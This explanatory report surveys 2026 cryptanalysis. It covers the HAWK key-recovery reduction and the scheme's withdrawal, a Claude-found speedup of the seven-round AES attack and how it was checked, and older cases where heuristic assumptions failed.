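Falcon's public key is a single quotient, h = g/f, calculated modulo a number q from two short secret polynomials f and g. Different secret matrices can produce the same h even when their vectors have different lengths and angles, so an attacker who knows only h can't write down the equations that link V to Q. Without those equations, the lattice in the first step has 2n dimensions instead of n, and the attacker gains nothing.

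The attack also depends on the determinant of the secret matrix. HAWK's matrix has determinant 1, so V is always among the shortest vectors in its lattice. Falcon's has determinant q, so the matrix corresponding to V is q times as long and no longer stands out from other vectors. Straznickas and Weis tried several related constructions against Falcon and found none that helped. A working variant could still exist, but this attack depends on two features of HAWK that Falcon lacks.

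### Disclosure, confirmation and withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026. Thomas Pornin and others on the team reviewed it and pointed out where credit for some of its components belonged. On 28 July Anthropic published the paper and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list for its post-quantum competitions.

The fullest account of the discussion there comes from Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic audits. Within about five hours, a cryptographer replied that the result had been independently verified. HAWK's team withdrew the scheme the next morning, about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had already had weeks to examine the mathematics, which partly explains the speed. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, the official list of candidates, now records the withdrawal.

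The designers' confirmation is strong evidence because they knew the scheme better than anyone and had every reason to look for a mistake. They agreed that the attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs. The Hacker News found no independent rerun of the program in late July, and *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* had found none by 8 August. The case for the attack therefore rests on a proof that HAWK's designers accepted and on Anthropic's runs. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) also posted a similar but weaker reduction that week, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. Anyone with a comparable server could repeat the test on their own key.

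The obvious repair was to make HAWK bigger. The solver's dimension is n/2 + 1, so doubling n would restore it to roughly what the designers had assumed. By heuristic estimates, HAWK-1024 now offers security of about 2^146.5, close to the 2^150 originally claimed for HAWK-512, so anyone who wanted that level would have to use the larger version. But one participant on the mailing list had pointed out that a HAWK-1024 public key and signature together take up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, a version of NIST's existing signature standard. HAWK would then lose its main advantage, which is its small size.

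HAWK's team also considered replacing the two-by-two matrix with a larger one, and concluded that either change would make the scheme uncompetitive. Moving to a different family of polynomials would not have restored the original security margin either. In some families the sign flip has no counterpart, but Straznickas and Weis estimate that the weaker construction based on complex conjugation would still cut the block size to about 72% of its original value. Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK was "not completely broken" and that a secure version remains possible. He said the designers had pushed for as much efficiency as they could get and had gone one step too far.

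## Attacks too expensive to run: seven rounds of AES

Nobody can run the second attack that Anthropic published in July 2026. It recovers the key of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven, and it needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Just sending them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years, according to the walkthrough *An improved attack on 7-round AES*. The evidence for the attack therefore consists of proofs, experiments on its parts and a count of operations. Nasr and Carlini present the attack and this evidence in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. Much of the attack comes from work published between 2008 and 2013, so the new parts need the most checking.

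### A table for the middle rounds

This is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker works forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext, and looks for a match in the middle of the cipher.

In 2008 Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk found a regularity in four rounds of AES. It concerns 256 blocks that are identical except in one byte, which takes every possible value. Encrypting these blocks for four rounds and recording one byte of each result gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 conceivable sequences of that length, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole sequence. An attacker can compute all the possible sequences in advance, without knowing the key, and store them in a table.

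To attack seven rounds, the attacker uses the table to describe the middle four, with one round before them and two after. The attacker can work out the sequence in the middle by guessing only a few key bytes in the outer rounds, because each round mixes bytes only in groups of four. Any guess whose sequence isn't in the table is wrong, and the attacker discards it. A guess that survives is almost certainly right, because a random sequence has practically no chance of being one of the 2^200 in the table.

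The trouble is the size of the table. AES-128 has only 2^128 keys, so an attacker would do far better to try them all.

### How the table shrank

Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir made two improvements in 2010. They noticed that one of the unknown key bytes affects only the order of the 256 values, so they stored a multiset, which records how often each value occurs but not their order. They then no longer had to guess that byte. Nine guessed bytes remained: four at the start, four at the end and one in the second-to-last round.

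Their other improvement, differential enumeration, shrank the table by using a pair of messages whose difference spreads through the middle rounds in a set pattern, from one byte to four, then to all sixteen, then back to four and one. When the difference covers all sixteen bytes, it has only 2^32 possible values before the S-boxes (the fixed tables that replace each byte) and 2^32 after them. Knowing the difference on both sides of an S-box leaves, on average, one possible value for the byte itself. The sixteen middle bytes can therefore take only 2^64 values instead of 2^128, which reduces the table to 2^127 entries. However, the attacker has to collect enough encryptions to include such a pair. The balanced version of this attack took 2^116 time, making it the first of its family to beat exhaustive search on AES-128.

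Derbez, Fouque and Jean showed in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013) that the same pattern also restricts the other unknown bytes. Ten bytes were enough to determine each table entry, so the table needed only 2^80 entries. The largest requirement was then the 2^113 chosen plaintexts. They reduced this to 2^105 by allowing two bytes to differ at a point where the earlier version allowed only one, which makes suitable pairs easier to find. This version takes 2^99 time and 2^90 blocks of storage.

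The 2^99 comes from the following count:

1. The attacker requests 2^41 batches of 2^64 plaintexts, which contain about 2^168 usable pairs. The ciphertexts rule out all but about 2^72 of these.
2. For each remaining pair, the differences leave about 2^8 possibilities for the four key bytes at the start and 2^8 for the four at the end. They say nothing about the ninth byte, which has 2^8 values of its own, so there are 2^24 guesses per pair.
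3. That makes 2^96 guesses in all. Testing one takes about as much work as eight encryptions, which gives 2^99.

On average, one pair follows the pattern, but the attacker may get none, so the attack succeeds about 63% of the time. The new attack has the same success rate.

### Cancelling the ninth byte

Nasr and Carlini's attack no longer requires guessing the ninth byte. It exploits the structure of the AES S-box, which treats bytes as elements of a finite field, a number system with 256 elements in which addition is XOR and every element except zero has a reciprocal. The S-box takes a byte's reciprocal, applies a fixed linear map L, and adds a constant.

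Call the ninth key byte κ. If the other eight bytes are right, the attacker knows v = S(a) ⊕ κ for each of the 256 messages, where a is the byte in the middle of the cipher. One message serves as a reference, and its middle byte is s. The table stores the differences d = a ⊕ s. The attacker can now relate the known values to the stored ones:

1. XOR each v with the reference message's v. Both κ and the S-box's constant cancel, leaving L(1/a ⊕ 1/s).
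2. Undo L, which leaves 1/a ⊕ 1/s. This equals d divided by s(s ⊕ d).
3. Take the reciprocal. The result is g = s²/d ⊕ s.

The unknown s has replaced the key byte. This is still progress, because s changes every entry in the list in the same simple way, turning 1/d into s²/d + s. The attacker therefore needs a fingerprint, a short value computed from the list, that stays the same under such changes.

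You can see why this is possible with ordinary numbers. Multiplying 1, 4 and 6 by 3 and adding 5 gives 8, 17 and 23. The distances from the first number grow from 3 and 5 to 9 and 15, but their ratio stays the same.

Ratios alone aren't enough, because the attacker and the table list the values in different orders. The paper gives two solutions. One raises the differences between all pairs of values to various powers, adds up the results and takes ratios of the sums. The other, which the final attack uses, puts each list into a standard form, much as a statistician subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

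Claude called the technique a Möbius bridge, after the type of formula that links g and d. A later step recovers the ninth byte, so the attacker still gets the whole key. The technique can't remove another guess, because the remaining bytes reach the middle only after AES has mixed them with others.

### Why 256 times fewer guesses is not a 256-fold speedup

Without the ninth byte, the number of guesses drops from 2^96 to 2^88. This would make the attack 256 times faster if each guess took as much work as before, but the new fingerprint takes more work to compute.

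Nasr and Carlini compare the two by counting lookups in tables of 256 entries. They count one encryption as 160 lookups, one for each of the sixteen S-boxes in each of ten rounds. Derbez and colleagues had implicitly used the same figure when they counted five lookups as 1/32 of an encryption.

| Attack | Guesses | Lookups per guess | Total, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
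| New fingerprint, computed directly | 2^88 | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| With precomputed powers | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Also reusing work between similar guesses | 2^88 | 973 | 2^90.6 |
| Also storing partial decryptions | 2^88 | 540 | 2^89.75 |
| With the second fingerprint | 2^88 | 395 | 2^89.3 |

If the fingerprint were computed directly, the attack would be slower than the one from 2013. The precomputed powers bring it to 2^91.4, about 190 times faster than the 2013 attack, and the remaining shortcuts bring it to 2^89.3, about 830 times faster. Anthropic's range of 200 to 800 comes from these two figures. The upper end is above 256 because some of the shortcuts don't depend on the ninth byte. If the 2013 attack used those shortcuts too, the counted gain would be 256.

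These totals cover only the work on the victim's data. By the paper's figures, building the table adds another 2^88.75 with every shortcut in place, bringing the whole attack to about 2^90. Even the cautious total of 2^91.4 depends on processing the table's entries in an order that lets most of the work carry over from one to the next. Without that ordering, the table alone would take about 2^93.

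The convention leaves out some work, such as mixing the columns, and ignores the fact that modern processors can do many lookups at once. It is fairest when two attacks perform similar operations. Researchers can check such a count for six rounds of AES by running the attacks, but nobody can afford to do this for seven. *Partial Sums Meet FFT* compared a new six-round attack needing about 2^46.4 additions with an older one needing 2^52 S-box computations. These counts suggest that the new attack is about 50 times faster. On servers rented from Amazon, the older attack took 4,859 minutes and cost $497, while the new one took 48 minutes and cost $5, an improvement of about 100 times.

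### Checking the parts

Claude Mythos Preview produced the attack, the shortcuts and the arguments for their correctness. Nasr and Carlini designed numerical checks, had a language model carry them out, and released the code so others can repeat them. An error could make the attack miss the right key, produce too many false matches to identify it, or fail because its parts don't work together.

**The right key matches.** The three-step derivation above proves that the right guess leads to the stored fingerprint, apart from a complication with zero. Zero has no reciprocal, so AES defines its reciprocal as zero, which breaks the formula for about two of the 255 values in a typical list. If the number of broken values is even, the errors cancel. If it is odd, the fingerprint is wrong. The attacker therefore computes a second version with an extra zero added to the list, and one of the two versions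 always matches unless s is zero. That case occurs once in 256 times and requires slightly more data. The proof is short enough to check by hand, but it doesn't cover wrong guesses.

**Wrong keys don't match too often.** The table stores 13 bytes of each fingerprint. If wrong key guesses produce random-looking fingerprints, about one lookup in 4,000 will match an entry by accident. The whole attack would then produce roughly 2^76 false matches, which a second test can remove with little computation. A hidden pattern in the fingerprints could produce far more false matches.

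The Lean proof addresses this risk by showing that a list of 255 random bytes has a fingerprint in a given set of size N with probability at most N × 2^−200. With 2^89 stored fingerprints and 2^88 lookups, the expected number of false matches would be at most 2^−23. But the theorem covers the full 256-bit fingerprint, and the table stores only 13 bytes of it. The theorem also assumes that wrong guesses produce random lists, which nobody has proved. Nasr and Carlini conclude that the proof rules out a structural flaw in the fingerprint, and that their estimate of false matches rests on experiments. They are less careful in the overview near the start of their paper, where they present the proof as showing that the attack rejects wrong keys. The walkthrough mentioned above wrongly describes it as a check of the bridge formula.

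In one experiment, they generated three billion random lists and counted how often two fingerprints began with the same bytes. The second type of fingerprint behaved almost as predicted for the first six or seven bytes, the most that a sample of this size can test. They extrapolated from this result to 13 bytes.

The same experiment exposed a defect in the first type. In the version with the extra zero, the first six bytes almost determine the seventh, so the fingerprint carries only about 85 bits of information, while the attack needs about 91. This is one reason the final attack uses the second type. The cautious total of 2^91.4 assumed the first type, but it still holds because the second type gives 2^91.3 when calculated the same way.

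Nasr and Carlini also tested wrong guesses on real seven-round AES. For one random key, they tried all 2^32 values of the four key bytes at the end. Only the correct value gave the right fingerprint. Wrong values matched at most five of its 13 bytes, and partial matches were about as common as expected by chance. The experiment tests the assumption that the Lean proof leaves open, but only for one key, four of the eight guessed bytes and a single table entry.

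**The parts work together.** Nasr and Carlini also ran the complete attack on a miniature seven-round AES with a two-by-two grid of six-bit cells, which gives it a 24-bit key. They built the whole table, with about 2^36 entries, and recovered all eight keys they tried. Lookups matched the table 4.60% of the time, against a predicted 4.59%. The rate is this high because they stored the table in a compressed form that often gives false matches. The attack made 64 times fewer lookups than the 2013 version. A six-bit cell has 64 possible values, so this corresponds to the factor of 256 for a byte.

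Exhaustive search would find a 24-bit key much faster, so the miniature tests only whether the attack is correct. It is good evidence that no step is missing and that the steps fit together, but it can't confirm the figures for lists four times as long or for a far larger table.

The last of these tests used full-size AES-128, again with seven rounds, and took two shortcuts. The program used its knowledge of the key to pick a suitable message, since finding one without the key requires 2^105 plaintexts. It also built only the one table entry that should match, along with about 17 million decoys. It then had to pick the right guess out of more than 16,000 and work out the rest of the key. It recovered all 50 random keys, with no false match in 1.66 million lookups.

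The shortcuts limit where an undetected error could be. The method of finding the pair is unchanged from the 2013 attack, which cryptographers have had thirteen years to examine. The full size of the table affects correctness mainly through the number of false matches, so the estimate of that number is the least certain new part of the argument.

### Evidence from other cryptographers

Nasr and Carlini thank Eyal Ronen and most of the people behind the 2010 and 2013 attacks (Dunkelman, Keller, Shamir, Derbez and Jean) for comments on an early draft. The acknowledgement shows that they read the draft, but not that they checked every step.

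Stronger support came from a paper that reached the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server for cryptographers, one day after Anthropic's announcement. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also exploit the reciprocal inside the S-box to speed up the 2013 attack. They use the cross-ratio, a quantity computed from four values that stays the same when a formula like the one linking g and d is applied to all four. They report savings in time and memory, both in building the table and in using it. The paper also contains two other techniques and new results on three and four rounds, so the work was probably well under way before the announcement. It doesn't check Nasr and Carlini's figures, but it makes a basic mistake in the central idea much less likely, because a second group found that the same property of the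 S-box speeds up the same attack.

Bao and colleagues also remark that cryptographers had studied the mathematics of the reciprocal thoroughly but, surprisingly, had not examined its use in attacks of this kind. They could have done so since at least 2013.

### Would the attack really be faster?

Matthew Green raised a different doubt the day after the announcement. He accepted that the technique was interesting, but thought it unclear how real the speedup was. The speedup is only theoretical, and it might disappear once someone works out every detail.

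Nasr and Carlini address this kind of doubt by timing the two operations that their estimate multiplies, building one table entry and testing one candidate. A candidate is one guess of the eight outer key bytes for one pair. The 2013 attack has to try all 256 values of the ninth byte for each candidate, and its times include this work.

| | New attack | 2013 attack with the new shortcuts | 2013 attack as published |
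|---|---|---|---|
| One table entry, in processor cycles | 376 | 287 | 11,493 |
| One candidate, in processor cycles | 649 | 117,141 | 371,236 |
| Projected total, in processor cycles | 2^98.0 | 2^104.84 | 2^106.50 |

By these timings, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the published one and about 115 times faster than the 2013 attack with the same shortcuts. The counts had given factors of about 840 and 256. The measured program lacked one of the shortcuts, which explains part of the difference. The projection also uses a table of 2^80 entries for the 2013 attack, although the version with 2^105 plaintexts needs 2^88. Correcting this would raise the older attack's total by at most about 3%.

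On the miniature cipher, the new attack would take longer than the improved 2013 attack to recover a single key, about 28 minutes compared with 25. Its table took 27 minutes to build, while the old one took 14. Once the tables were built, the new attack took 38 seconds per key and the 2013 attack took 680. The full-size attack is different because the 2013 version would spend nearly all its time testing candidates, which is the part that the new fingerprint speeds up.

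The timings resolve most of Green's doubt. The extra work of computing the fingerprint does not cancel the gain, even when a processor does it. The timings exclude the time needed to fetch entries from a table of about 2^90 blocks, since no memory that large exists. The new attack reads its table far less often than the old attack does, so including the fetch time would probably increase its advantage.

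The comparison with exhaustive search is less reliable. The measured total is equivalent to 2^90.4 ordinary software encryptions. But many processors have special instructions for AES, and on the test machine an encryption using them took only 5.63 cycles. Measured in these faster encryptions, the total is 2^95.5. Anyone trying every key would use those instructions, so the attack's advantage over exhaustive search is about five bits smaller than the software figure suggests.

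### Which attack is best depends on the cost held fixed

The speedup of 200 to 800 times is between attacks that use 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Attacks are commonly compared by the largest of their time, memory and data requirements. Nasr and Carlini point out that data was the largest before and still is, so their main attack is no improvement by this measure. Derbez and colleagues had already described a version in 2013 that does better on it. They prepared 2^8 tables for differences in different positions, which gave each pair more chances to match and reduced the data the attacker needed.

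Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), an edited record of the model's work, lists another strong attack on seven rounds. This attack uses impossible differentials, discarding any key that would imply a difference the cipher can never produce. It is slower but needs far less memory.

| Attack on seven rounds of AES-128 | Data | Time | Memory |
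|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible differential | 2^105 | 2^106.88 | 2^74 |
| 2013, main version | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| 2013, balanced version | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
| 2026, main version | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | about 2^90 |
| 2026, balanced version | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 | 2^96.1 |

For the balanced 2026 version, Nasr and Carlini use 480 tables, built one at a time, and a fingerprint that uses only 16 of the 255 values in a list. The fingerprint depends on the order of the values, so the attacker has to guess the key byte that Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir avoided guessing. That brings the number of guessed bytes back to nine, but each table entry requires much less work. With 2013-style entries, the same 480 tables would bring the largest complexity to 2^99.2, slightly worse than before.

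The largest complexity falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. This version also assumes that wrong candidates match each byte of a fingerprint only by chance. Nasr and Carlini tested this assumption down to match rates of 2^−62, but the attack relies on a rate of 2^−96. A longer fingerprint makes the assumption unnecessary but raises the largest complexity to 2^96.9, reducing the improvement to a little over fourfold.

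An attacker with unlimited data would choose the main version of 2026, and one with limited data would choose the balanced version. An attacker short of memory would still prefer the impossible differential attack, which needs about 65,000 times less storage than the main versions of 2013 and 2026.

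## Attacks that rest on unproved assumptions

Like many attacks, the balanced attack on seven-round AES depends on a heuristic assumption, which is an unproved statement used to argue that an attack works or to estimate the resources it needs. Cryptanalysts need such assumptions because they can't work out exactly how a cipher treats 2^128 blocks under 2^128 keys, or list all the short vectors of a lattice in 500 dimensions. So they treat part of the system as random and base their calculations on that.

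The most common assumption is that several events are independent, which lets a cryptanalyst multiply their probabilities. If the assumption is false, the attack can fail even when the algebra is correct, and nobody will see it fail if it takes too much computation to run.

### Trails that no message can follow

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of blocks that differ in a chosen way and looks for a particular difference in the output. A trail lists the difference expected after each round. Cryptanalysts calculate the probability that a pair stays on the trail through each round, then multiply these probabilities. Automated solvers now search for the trails with the highest products.

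The multiplication is valid only if the rounds are independent. But the key stays the same throughout an attack, so it adds no fresh randomness between rounds. Suppose a pair stays on the trail through one round only if a certain bit x is 0. The cipher then combines x with a key bit k, and the next round needs x ⊕ k to be 1. Each condition holds half the time, so the product is 1/4. In fact, the pair passes half the time if k is 1 and never if k is 0. Now suppose k also appears elsewhere in the trail, where another bit y and the combination y ⊕ k must both be 0:

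| Conditions | True probability if k = 0 | True probability if k = 1 | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 and x ⊕ k = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| y = 0 and y ⊕ k = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |

The estimate for the whole trail is 1/16, but no pair can follow it under any key.

Peyrin and Tan (2022), in *Mind Your Path*, found this kind of conflict in a published trail for SKINNY, a block cipher for small devices. Two parts of the trail restrict the same four bits of a round key, one to the values 0–3 and 8–11 and the other to 4–7 and 12–15, so no key satisfies both. They wrote a tool to find such conflicts and ran it on trails from eight articles. Of 43 SKINNY trails, 21 were impossible and only one worked for at least half of all keys. Of 15 trails for GIFT, another cipher for small devices, one was impossible and five worked for at least half of all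 keys.

Many of the other trails worked for only a small fraction of keys. One seven-round SKINNY trail had a stated probability of 2^−52, but according to Peyrin and Tan, it works for about one key in 64, with probability 2^−46. The stated figure is an average over all keys and isn't correct for any single key. An attacker would do 64 times better than expected against about one victim in 64 and fail against the rest.

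An attack can work even if a trail it uses is impossible. The SKINNY attack in the example relies on differentials, each of which combines all the trails with the same starting and final differences, so other trails may still make it work.

Errors of this kind were already known in designs that use only addition, rotation and XOR, where the carries in an addition create dependencies between neighbouring bits. *Analysis of Differential Attacks in ARX Constructions* (Leurent, 2012) used a toy version of the hash function Skein, small enough to test every combination of input and output differences. Checking each addition separately accepted 56.5 million combinations, but only 36 million were possible. Leurent's method, which tracks dependencies between neighbouring bits, accepted 40.8 million.

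The same method exposed contradictions in published attacks on Skein and BLAKE, both finalists in NIST's hash competition. Leurent confirmed one of the BLAKE contradictions by running many more trials than the attack should have needed and finding no suitable set of messages. The researchers who published the attack helped find a replacement trail, which made the attack valid but increased the computation it required. A near-collision attack on Skein seemed hard to repair.

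These errors went unnoticed partly because most trails have probabilities too low to test. But a contradiction may involve only a few rounds, and a cryptanalyst can then find it without testing the whole trail. The one in the SKINNY example arises within the first two rounds. Peyrin and Tan also tested their own method on a five-round trail. The method predicted that valid keys would fall into six groups, with trail probabilities from about 2^−35 to 2^−39, and measurements on 2,048 keys agreed. Cryptographers used to expect a trail's probability to vary widely between keys only over a few rounds, but *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours* (2025) notes several recent counterexamples on longer trails.

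### The dispute over dual attacks

Dual attacks target learning with errors, the problem behind ML-KEM. The attacker guesses part of the secret, and each guess produces a target point. The right guess gives a point near the lattice, while wrong guesses give points in random positions. The attacker tells them apart as follows:

1. Collect a huge number of short vectors from the dual lattice. The inner product of such a vector with any point of the original lattice is a whole number.
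2. Compute the inner product of each vector with the target. If the target is near the lattice, the results tend to be close to whole numbers. If it is random, they are spread evenly.
3. Give the target a score that rises with each result close to a whole number, and keep the guesses with the highest scores.

In 2021 Guo and Johansson used a fast Fourier transform to score many related guesses with little more computation than scoring one takes. MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption centre, improved the method further in 2022 and claimed that dual attacks now outperformed the main alternative. Its figures implied a substantial loss of security for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM.

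Both analyses assumed that different dual vectors contribute independently to the score. If so, a random target would almost never get a high score. The attack depends on this because it tests so many wrong guesses. Ducas and Pulles (2023), in *Does the Dual-Sieve Attack on Learning with Errors even Work?*, examined the consequences of this assumption, which had received very little scrutiny.

They found that the independence assumption led to a contradiction. Some random targets land closer to the lattice than the right one does, by luck. With the parameters in both claims, the assumption implies that false alarms, in which a wrong guess outscores the right one, are much rarer than these closer targets. That can't be right, because closer targets score higher on average. If the attacker tests 2^60 wrong guesses and one in 2^40 lands closer than the right one, about a million wrong guesses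 would tend to outscore it.

The assumption led to a second contradiction in a more extreme setting. It implied that the attack could recognise targets with errors slightly larger than the typical distance between a random point and the lattice. A theorem shows that this is impossible even with unlimited computing power.

In experiments, the share of random targets that reached a given score fell steeply as the score increased, as predicted, but then leveled off. This error appears only at the rare high scores that determine whether the attack works, so an experiment that measured only ordinary scores would have supported the assumption. The scores of correct targets also varied far more than predicted and were low more often, so the attack would sometimes miss the correct guess.

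Ducas and Pulles (2026), in *Accurate Score Prediction for Dual-Sieve Attacks*, traced the dependence between individual scores to the target's distance from the lattice. Scaling up a target scales all its inner products together, so the scores rise and fall together. Their new model fixes this distance before treating the scores as independent. Its predictions for random targets agreed well with tests using 2^48 samples in each of four dimensions from 40 to 70. The model is still heuristic, and these dimensions are far smaller than those in ML-KEM, but the tests covered the rare high scores that the old model got wrong.

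As of 2026, the old independence assumption is known to be false. Ducas and Pulles consider the claims that depend on it unsubstantiated, and think those by MATZOV and by Guo and Johansson are probably far from reality. They leave open how well the best dual attack works. Correcting an analysis doesn't always make an attack much worse. When researchers found the same mistake in a related attack on error-correcting codes, the repaired version's asymptotic complexity was higher only by logarithmic factors. Work on dual attacks has continued, and ALMASTY's *Assessing the impact of a variant of the lastest dual attack* (2024) describes a new variant.

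### Counting equations: the XSL claim against AES

In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk claimed that a method called XSL could, at least in theory, break AES with a 256-bit key. Like the 2026 attack on seven rounds, XSL exploited the reciprocal in the S-box, which makes the input and output of each S-box satisfy quadratic equations. Combining these equations across the cipher turns key recovery into solving a system, which for AES-128 has 8,000 equations in 1,600 unknown bits.

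To solve such a system, XSL uses linearisation, which treats every product of unknowns, such as x₁x₂, as a new unknown. Ordinary linear algebra can then find the solution if there are about as many independent equations as unknowns. To get enough equations, XSL multiplies the existing ones by selected products of the original unknowns. This also creates new unknowns, so XSL uses products that create as few as possible.

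The claim depended on counting the new equations as independent. For example, x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 6 are not independent, because the second is just the first doubled. Multiplying equations creates similar repetitions. If two of the equations are f = 0 and g = 0, multiplying the first by g and the second by f gives fg = 0 both times, but the XSL estimate counted such results separately.

*An Analysis of the XSL Algorithm* (Cid and Leurent, 2005) also reports a more basic fault. For AES-128, the published method starts the multiplication with 1,600 equations and 11,200 products. It needs the S-box equations to make up the difference, but its rule for choosing multipliers prevents the attacker from using them. The method therefore can't solve the system, however many multiplications the attacker carries out.

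The natural repair is to relax this rule. Cid and Leurent showed that the repaired method amounts to running an older method, XL, on a larger system of equations. They estimated that the repaired method would take at least 2^492 operations against AES-128, even with optimistic assumptions about the cost of linear algebra, while exhaustive search takes at most 2^128. Their results remove the basis for this attack, but don't rule out every algebraic attack on AES. Experiments had provided little check on the original estimate because the systems were so large that even small examples were hard to test.

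### Explaining a signal found by a neural network

The opposite problem is an attack that works for reasons nobody understands. In *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 using Deep Learning*, Gohr (2019) trained neural networks to tell whether two ciphertexts came from plaintexts with a chosen difference or a random one. Speck32/64 is a small 22-round cipher that uses only addition, rotation and XOR. On versions with up to eight rounds, the networks were more accurate than the standard method, which relies only on the probabilities of differences.

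Gohr used the networks to speed up key recovery on 11 rounds. The attacker guesses the last round key, decrypts one round and uses the network to score the result. Anyone could measure a network's accuracy on fresh data, so there was little doubt that the signal existed. But it was unclear what the signal was, or whether conventional cryptanalysis could use it.

Gohr's experiments suggested that the networks used information beyond the differences. *SoK* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the work that followed. In 2021 Benamira, Gerault, Peyrin and Tan studied ciphertext pairs to which a five-round network gave high scores. Many of these pairs had the same differences in certain bits two rounds earlier. Benamira and colleagues then modified the network so that part of it produced only zeros and ones, which let them read off some of the functions it had learned. Another team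 removed most of the network's layers with almost no loss of accuracy on seven and eight rounds.

In 2023, four years after Gohr's result, Bao, Lu, Yao and Zhang wrote explicit rules for part of the signal. The rules describe correlations between bit values when a pair passes through an addition. Adding them to a conventional distinguisher made it more accurate, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than a picture of the network's internal activity would be. Bao and colleagues linked the rules to the kind of dependencies between neighbouring bits that Leurent had studied. The networks had been using information that the usual multiplication of probabilities leaves out.

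By February 2025, 238 works had cited Gohr's paper. *Survey*, by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, reviewed 71 papers on neural distinguishers. Most follow-up work tried other ciphers or network designs. In their earlier review, Gerault and colleagues found severe methodological faults in some peer-reviewed papers. In 2022, neural networks helped produce the first practical attack on 13 rounds of Speck32/64. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues listed in July 2026 reached 14 rounds and took about 2^61 operations, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

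### Four heuristics against HAWK

*Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, June 2026) proposed an attack that would recover a HAWK key in polynomial time. If it worked, larger keys would do little to protect HAWK, because the attack's running time would grow only as a fixed power of the key size. The result depended on four number-theoretic heuristics, which Nelson and colleagues considered very plausible but had not tested. They stated that they were not claiming to have broken HAWK.

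The algorithm changes HAWK's public matrix at random without changing the underlying key. Each change produces a new version of a related number-theoretic problem. Most versions are hard, but occasionally one is easy, and solving it reveals a working key. The attacker keeps changing the matrix until an easy version appears.

The work an attack requires depends mainly on how rare the easy versions are. For HAWK-512, where n = 512, an attacker would need about 134 million tries if one in n³ versions were easy, but 2^128 tries if only one in 2^(n/4) were. The algebra for solving an easy version would be the same in both cases.

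Earlier work had shown how a similar approach could fail on HAWK. For some related lattices, an attacker can find the key by listing the few solutions of x² + y² = q. For HAWK, the equation has four squares instead of two, and Chevignard and Mureau (2025) argued in *Ideally HAWKward* that it would almost certainly have too many solutions to list. In ordinary whole numbers, for example, 101 can be written as a sum of two squares in 8 ways and as a sum of four squares in 816, counting signs and order.

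Nobody had implemented the new attack when Nelson and colleagues posted it. Saarinen (2026) did so in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* and ran it at increasing values of n. The amount of computation grew at a rate consistent with an exponential and soon became impractical. A single test at small n could have succeeded without revealing this growth.

The experiments helped trace the problem to the fourth heuristic. It relied on a count of ideals (sets of numbers with a certain algebraic structure) that left out a large class called fractional ideals. Independent experiments supported the other three heuristics. Because Nelson and colleagues had stated each assumption separately, a critic could show which one failed without rejecting the whole argument.

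On 30 June, five days after submitting the paper, Nelson and colleagues added a correction. They now accept that the fourth heuristic is insufficient and that the algorithm appears to take more than polynomial time. The reduction by Straznickas and Weis, by contrast, does not rely on heuristics.

Saarinen concludes that the attack by Nelson and colleagues is unlikely to threaten HAWK in its present form. Experiments at small sizes can't settle how the computation the attack needs grows at larger ones, so Saarinen also provides a computer-checked proof that it grows faster than any polynomial. That proof is also conditional, and Saarinen lists its assumptions.

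## Machine-checked proofs and the 2026 quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices. The main one presents a quantum algorithm for some of the structured problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Nobody can test it at full size because no quantum computer is nearly large enough. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told the Wall Street Journal that this makes such findings hard to verify, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

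The evidence for the quantum algorithm is therefore a proof. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reported that unreleased Claude models found the results and that Anthropic posted the papers on GitHub with machine-checked proofs. The proofs use Lean, which also checked one step of the attack on seven-round AES. Readers need to know what the theorem covers to judge what Lean adds.

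### Ring-LWE and Module-LWE

In learning with errors (LWE), the attacker must recover s from A and t = As + e, with all arithmetic modulo q (3329 in ML-KEM). In plain LWE, every entry of A is an independent random number. Ring-LWE instead uses polynomials of the same kind as HAWK's, with n coefficients and the rule ζ^n = −1. When n is a power of two, mathematicians call this system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n. Multiplying a polynomial by ζ moves each coefficient up one place, and the last one returns to the front with its sign flipped. With n = 4, the list (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (−4, 1, 2, 3), then (−3, −4, 1, 2), then (−2, −3, −4, 1). These four lists are the columns of a matrix, so four numbers determine all sixteen entries.

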